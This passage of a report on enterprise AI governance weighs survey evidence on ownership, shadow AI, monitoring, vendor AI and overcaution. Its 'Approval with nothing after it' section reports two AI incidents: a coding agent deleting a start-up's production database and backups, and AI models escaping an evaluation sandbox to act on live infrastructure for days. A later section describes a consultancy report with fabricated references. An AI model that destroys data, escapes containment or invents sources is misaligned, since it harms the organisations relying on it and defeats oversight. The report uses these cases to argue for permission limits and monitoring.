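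Company profit would be a poor outcome for this trial because too many other things affect it for the effect of one committee seat to be visible. The researchers should publish their main outcomes and analysis plan before the first draw, so that nobody can revise the measures after seeing which ones show an effect. They should also report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, so that each organisation can weigh the two for itself.

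A cheaper version would randomise meetings. Both nominees would join the committee, and a draw before each meeting would decide which of them attended and voted. About 65 committees might be enough, because each would serve as its own comparison. However, colleagues could learn the sceptic's questions and ask them when she is away, which would be good for the hospital but would make her effect look smaller than it is.

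The trial should begin with sceptics. Testing change-resistant members as well would need a third group of about 64 committees, and hospitals may be reluctant to give such members a vote. A smaller study could let them speak but not vote, and count how often they raise a fact missing from the committee's papers.

Some organisations have changed their membership rules, so researchers could study the effects without assigning members at random. When the US government replaced its rules for federal agencies in 2025, personnel and programme offices lost their guaranteed seats on AI governance boards. Researchers could compare waivers, withdrawn systems and reported failures, before and after the change, at agencies that kept those members and agencies that dropped them. Any difference might have other causes, because the two groups of agencies may differ in other ways and the new rules changed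 more than membership. But the records would at least show who sat on each board before the results came in.

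## How enterprise AI governance fails

AI governance fails when an organisation keeps using a tool it should have dropped, refuses one that would have helped, or doesn't know which tools it uses. A disappointing tool is not in itself a governance failure. If a hospital tries an ambient scribe in one clinic, finds that doctors spend longer correcting notes than they used to spend typing them, and drops the product, it has governed the tool well.

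| Failure | Usual cause | Early sign | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the decision | AI crosses several departments | Managers pass an incident report to each other | One accountable executive, and one owner per tool | Their time |
| The body can advise but not stop | Managers want to keep control of important projects | Projects continue unchanged after an objection | Power to suspend a project for a fixed period | Delays to some sound projects |
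| Rules exist on paper only | A policy is quick to write | Nobody can name a decision it changed | Audit a random sample of live tools | Auditors' time |
| Staff bypass review | Approval is slow, or approved tools are worse | AI subscriptions appear on expense claims | Better approved tools, and a period for declaring others | Licences and training |
| Nobody monitors after approval | Reviewers move on to the next project | No error reports since the launch | Monitoring hours written into the approval | Staff time for as long as the tool runs |
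| Purchased systems escape review | The purchase looks like a routine upgrade | Vendors announce features missing from the inventory | Local tests, and contracts that require disclosure | Testing, and some lost suppliers |
| The body is for show, or closes to save money | No senior manager depends on it | Cancelled meetings and empty seats | A separate budget, and directors' consent to closure | Money for a body that may not deserve it |
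| Too much caution | Reviewers get blamed for accidents but not for delays | Teams shrink proposals before submitting them | Deadlines, and a yearly look at refusals | Some extra wrong approvals |

Much of the 2026 evidence on these failures comes from surveys by companies that sell a remedy. The respondents were mostly managers describing their own employers. Such surveys can show that a failure is common, but their exact percentages are less reliable.

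### What the 95 per cent claim counted

The best-known figure about failure is that roughly 95 per cent of corporate generative AI pilots show no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA, a group at MIT, released in July 2025. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

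The figure concerns AI tools made for a particular task. Sixty per cent of the organisations had investigated such a tool, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into use with an effect on productivity or profit that users or executives considered marked and lasting. The remaining 95 per cent include the 80 per cent that never ran a pilot. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. About 40 per cent of organisations reported success with general-purpose chatbots.

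The researchers did not compare organisations with strong and weak oversight. They blamed most failures on tools that did not learn from feedback or fit the way people worked. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in this diagnosis. A low success rate could mean that committees approved bad projects, but it could also mean that organisations used pilots as intended, trying many ideas cheaply and stopping the weak ones.

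Later figures on returns are less bleak. ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* describes a survey that the data company Cloudera commissioned in September 2026. Of the respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 23 per cent said AI returned more than it cost and 57 per cent said it broke even. These figures are also opinions rather than audited accounts, and are just as uninformative about governance.

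### Nobody in charge, or nobody with the power to stop

The use of AI involves several departments, so each can reasonably assume that another is responsible. When an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, the clinic may call it a software fault, the IT department may call it a clinical matter, and the vendor may point to a contract that requires doctors to check every note.

*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 514 chief information security officers, in which 15 to 19 per cent, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. IANS, which sells security research and advice, ran the survey with Artico Search, an executive recruiter. Both could gain business if companies created new posts.

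The share was similar at small and large companies, but only 73 respondents worked at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, so that group's figure comes from 11 to 14 people. Some companies without a single owner may share the responsibility through a committee. Even where one executive holds the job, companies differ on which one. The most common owner was the security chief at companies with revenue under $1 billion (26 per cent), the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion (38 per cent), and the chief AI officer at larger ones (22 per cent).

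Making the board of directors responsible for AI doesn't settle who answers for a particular failure. IBM, which sells software for governing AI, surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. According to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026), 98 per cent said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But there was little agreement on who was responsible when an AI agent did harm. Only 17 per cent named the chief information officer or chief technology officer, which was the most common answer.

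The executive also needs control over the systems. IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026) reports on another IBM survey, of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. An executive in that position may have to explain a failure she could not have prevented. Before accepting the job, she should ask for a list of the systems it covers and written authority to suspend each one.

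Many AI governance leaders cannot halt a project on their own authority. For *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), EY, which advises companies on AI, polled 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed safety and ethical standards. Another 42 per cent said a halt required the board or chief executive. The split may differ at a hospital or a bank, because many technology companies build AI as well as use it.

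A chief executive can reasonably have the last word on a major product, but there is a risk that the project continues while they decide. A charter could let the governance leader suspend any project for ten working days, and let the chief executive lift the suspension only in writing. Some sound projects would be delayed by two weeks, but the organisation would have a record whenever the chief executive overruled the governance leader.

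Authority over money matters too. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports that in an IBM survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders in 33 countries, just 16 per cent of British chief AI officers had full authority over AI investment. Across all countries, the leaders with the best results from AI were more than twice as likely as others to limit or halt funding for underperforming projects that had senior support. IBM selected these leaders for their results, so the survey cannot show that their willingness to stop projects caused those results.

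### Policies that change no decisions

A company can copy someone else's AI policy in an afternoon and carry on as before. A public company can just as easily add AI to the list of risks it gives investors. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The share of their directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025.

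The Conference Board, a non-profit research group, also surveyed 130 executives, and only 23 per cent considered their board highly fluent in AI. Its researcher Andrew Jones says many companies are still working out who is responsible for oversight and how problems should reach the board. The rise in disclosure does not prove that the risks grew sevenfold or that anyone manages them, because companies gain some legal protection just by listing a risk.

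Estimates of how many companies have an AI policy vary widely. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 9 per cent of 3,048 US companies disclosed one, and 8 per cent disclosed that their board oversees AI. In the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026), 98 per cent of 202 senior AI executives at US public companies worth more than $1 billion said their company had a formal policy. EY's companies were larger on average, but most of the gap probably arises because ISS counted only policies that companies disclosed, while EY counted any that executives said existed. ISS rates companies' governance for investors and would benefit from more disclosure, while EY sells help with putting policies into practice.

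The rest of EY's results suggest that many of these policies are hard to enforce. Of the decision-makers, 26 per cent said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. Roughly half of the companies testing or using agents had not updated their governance to cover them. And 36 per cent had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.

Formal checks did seem to find problems. Of the companies that put a deployment through an assurance review, 92 per cent found something wrong, and the reviews went on to change decisions. EY sells assurance reviews, and the figure may include trivial faults as well as dangerous ones. Neely, himself a consultant, draws from it the useful question of when a review last changed a deployment decision.

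An internal auditor could choose ten live tools at random from invoices and software logs, and ask for each one's owner, approval, conditions and latest monitoring results. The official inventory is a poor source for the sample because it omits tools that nobody registered. If a fifth of the tools in use never received approval, a sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At half a day for each tool, this would take one auditor a week.

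### Shadow AI and managers who skip review

Shadow AI is the use of AI at work that the organisation has not approved or does not know about. A doctor whose hospital is still reviewing AI scribes might record her patients with an app on her own phone. She gets home an hour earlier, but the hospital has no contract with the app's maker and no way to find out where the recordings went.

Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Of these, 31 per cent reported unapproved tools in use, and 32 per cent believed that people used AI in ways their compliance team would reject. Unapproved use is probably more common than this, since managers can report only the use they have noticed. Avanade, whose chief executive comments on the findings, is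 a technology consultancy that sells help with AI projects.

The figures were higher in EY's poll of executives at technology companies, who said 52 per cent of AI initiatives within departments had no formal approval or oversight. Forty-five per cent of the executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools in the previous year. Because this figure includes suspected leaks, the number of companies that actually lost data could be much smaller.

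People who use shadow AI often know the risk. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne's researchers about uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and said that "blocking access doesn't work". The tools employers provide are partly to blame. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, linked employees' use of unapproved tools to the approved options.

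The most promising remedy is therefore an approved tool that does the job about as well as the unapproved one. The organisation could also give staff a month to declare, without punishment, which AI tools they use, which would show the review board what people need. After that, software can detect connections to known AI services. Detection costs money for licences and staff time, and it involves monitoring employees' internet use, which in Germany would normally need the works council's consent.

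Some employees do the opposite and avoid the tools their employer has approved. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) reports on a Sapio Research survey of 5,000 employees who use AI or automation. Some used AI only because their company required it, and others redid work by hand because they could not tell how the system had reached its answer. Most said nobody had fully consulted them about how AI would fit into their jobs. A manager who looks only at logins to the approved tool could overestimate how much work employees do with it and miss the tools they prefer.

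Organisations sometimes bypass their own AI rules, although shadow AI among junior staff gets most of the attention. In EY's September survey, 47 per cent of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Training junior staff will not prevent this. A better remedy is to allow official exceptions for urgent cases. A named executive must sign each exception, the board of directors sees it, and it expires after 30 days. This adds some paperwork, and a few managers will dislike having to sign.

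### Approval with nothing after it

Oversight can end at approval, and interviews with six German officials in a 2025 paper by Schmitz and colleagues help to explain why. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and just one official described an AI-specific body with formal authority. Project teams consulted reviewers only when something changed, so nobody had a reason to call them about a system that ran without new features or data. The departments using the systems also saw additional oversight duties as a burden.

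Officials who had worked in cross-functional teams, where reviewers helped to manage the project, reported smoother governance and more successful projects. Six interviews are too few to establish that this works generally, and people in such teams may like them for reasons unrelated to safety. Reviewers who help to run a project for months also spend less time on other projects and may find it harder to criticise their teammates' work.

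The gap between approving AI agents and monitoring them is large, even at organisations that use them widely. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published on 3 December, covers 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Fifty-two per cent monitored most or all of their agents live, and 65 per cent could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Only 6 per cent could monitor, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents.

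EY also reports that 99 per cent of the organisations had an agent problem or near miss in the past year. This figure includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked in time, so it is not a failure rate, and the survey did not measure severity. Among organisations that reported wrong actions, 77 per cent of those with all three abilities had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62 per cent of the rest. EY acknowledges that this is a correlation. The comparison is also hard to interpret because an organisation that monitors poorly will not notice some of the actions it failed to stop.

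Two incidents that Help Net Security described in September 2026 needed different checks. In one, a coding agent deleted a start-up's production database and its backups within nine seconds. Nobody can read an alert and intervene that quickly, so the missing check was a limit on the agent's permissions. An agent that can change live data should not be able to delete the backups. In the other incident, AI models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and acted on live infrastructure unnoticed for four and a half days. Containment failed first, but live monitoring could have shortened the incident to minutes or hours.

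Monitoring an ordinary AI tool can take little staff time. Suppose a hospital asks a clinician to compare 20 of its AI scribe's notes with the recordings each week. At six minutes a note, this takes two hours. If one note in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, the clinician will find the first one after about ten weeks on average. Checking 100 notes a week would reduce this to two weeks but would take ten hours a week. A review board can choose between these workloads when it approves the scribe, and refuse approval if no department will provide the hours.

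### Bought software and bought work

An organisation that reviews its own AI projects carefully may hardly look at AI from its suppliers. In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 54 per cent of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI used by key vendors and partners. Only 21 per cent continuously monitored the risks of third-party AI.

A well-documented example from before generative AI is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a leading American supplier of patient record software, and hundreds of hospitals used the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, comparing the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model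 scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation.

At the alert threshold that the researchers tested, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were roughly as follows:

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

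Epic objected that the test left out the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. That is a fair point about the exact figures, but it also means that a hospital should have tested the model on its own patients before clinicians saw the alerts. Michigan's researchers used existing records, so a test like theirs puts no patient at risk and mainly takes analysts' time. A small hospital without analysts could ask for results from a hospital with similar patients. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

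An organisation can also buy a consultant's work without knowing that AI was used in it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's account of the job, which the Department of Finance released, describes an in-depth comparison of the system's code with legislation and policy. DEWR published the 237-page report in July 2025.

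Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was full of invented references. Fortune (2025) reported that the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. By 27 August DEWR was forwarding a journalist's questions about case citations to Deloitte, according to an email in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*.

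DEWR put a corrected version online on 3 October with more than a dozen of the errors removed, according to the local news site Region. BusinessNow.mt reports that the new version also disclosed Deloitte's use of tools based on the language model GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The corrected version needed more corrections, and DEWR replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

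The simplest check Deloitte missed was opening every source the report cited. At five minutes each, 100 references take a little over eight hours, a tiny part of a A$439,000 job. This would have caught invented references whether or not AI had produced them. DEWR did not catch them before publishing the report either. A contract can require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and name the person who checked the result. Disclosure would have given the department a reason to look up some citations before publishing, though it would not have removed the errors by itself. Some suppliers will charge more for these terms, and a client will gain little from them if it never checks a citation itself.

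### Committees for show, and committees that close

A committee can keep meeting long after managers have stopped listening to it. Surveys are bad at detecting this, so most of the evidence comes from public cases such as Axon's dispute with its ethics board and the collapse of Google's council. IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East offers some indirect evidence. Eight in ten executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year, but only 40 per cent of those organisations reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents need a repair rather than a new rule. But if a committee sees several similar incidents and recommends nothing, or recommends changes that nobody makes, it is probably achieving little.

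Committees are also easy to cut when money is short, because their main benefit is preventing harm, which is hard to see. In Cloudera's survey, 49 per cent of respondents said the costs of governance and compliance had risen faster than they expected. A finance director who sees these costs but no recent accident may conclude that the committee is unnecessary. The early signs that a committee is losing support are cancelled meetings, unfilled seats and senior members sending deputies.

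An organisation can make it harder to close the committee hastily by giving it a two-year budget separate from the projects it reviews, and by letting only the board of directors close it. These measures also protect a useless committee, so when the budget comes up for renewal, the directors should ask which decisions the committee changed, what faults it found and how long its reviews took.

Closing a committee can also make sense once managers have learned to do its work. The directors should then be able to name who has taken over each of its powers, including the power to stop the use of an AI tool. If they can't, the organisation has lost a safeguard, even if its policy still describes one.

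### Too much caution

Refusing or delaying a good tool also does harm. Suppose an AI scribe saves each doctor 15 minutes a day, after allowing for the time spent correcting its notes. In a hospital with 200 doctors, each month of delay loses 1,000 hours of doctors' time (200 × 0.25 × 20 working days). The delay may be worthwhile if the board uses it to run a test that could reveal dangerous errors, but not if the proposal is just waiting for a signature.

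Managers often complain about delay. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87 per cent said AI projects needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. Of those, 91 per cent also said their company's way of approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective, so they were not simply asking for fewer checks. ITPro reports that 77 per cent of the 100 British AI leaders in the IBM survey thought risk, governance and compliance processes slowed them down. These people run the projects under review, so they have reason to notice delays more than the accidents that reviews prevent.

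Results from other surveys seem to conflict on whether governance is too slow or too weak. In Cloudera's survey, 75 per cent of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa named governance as a barrier, more than named any other, while only 28 per cent said AI was advancing faster than their controls could handle. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 77 per cent of organisations said AI adoption was already outpacing their governance. The questions and respondents differed, and each result suits the company that paid for the survey. Cloudera sells a data platform and promotes governance rules that move with the data, while IBM sells tools for controlling AI.

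Both complaints can be true of the same organisation. A board may spend months on the proposals that reach it while staff and managers use many other tools without asking. A stricter board could make the organisation less safe, because more people would bypass the board.

Excess caution is hard to see in a board's records. Teams may cut parts of a proposal before review, as some of the German officials did, and the records don't show what they cut. The board could ask project owners once a year what they decided not to propose and why. It could also re-examine a few proposals it refused, looking at what happened at other organisations that went ahead with similar ones.

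The usual advice for reducing delays is to send fewer cases to the central body, since a small rise in requests can multiply waiting times when a board is near capacity. The consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). In CPA Practice Advisor's article on the survey, *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, Tom Puthiyamadam, a senior partner at the firm, argues that overwhelmed central bodies slow work down without reducing risk. He wants organisations to set risk criteria centrally and let trained reviewers in each division or region apply them. The training costs money, and divisions may interpret the criteria differently, so the central body still has to check some of their decisions.

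Better rules need not reduce AI use. A legal commentary on Mondaq cites Cloud Security Alliance research in which organisations with comprehensive AI policies were nearly twice as likely to be early adopters of AI agents as those with partial guidelines. Clear rules may let people start sooner, but organisations already keen on agents also had more reason to write a policy.

A deadline for the board's decision can help if the consequence of missing it depends on the risk. If the board has not answered within ten working days, the owner of a low-risk tool could start a small trial that the board may end at any time. A high-risk proposal should never go ahead because the board was late. It should go to the accountable executive, who would have to find the reviewers more time or explain the delay to the people waiting for the tool.
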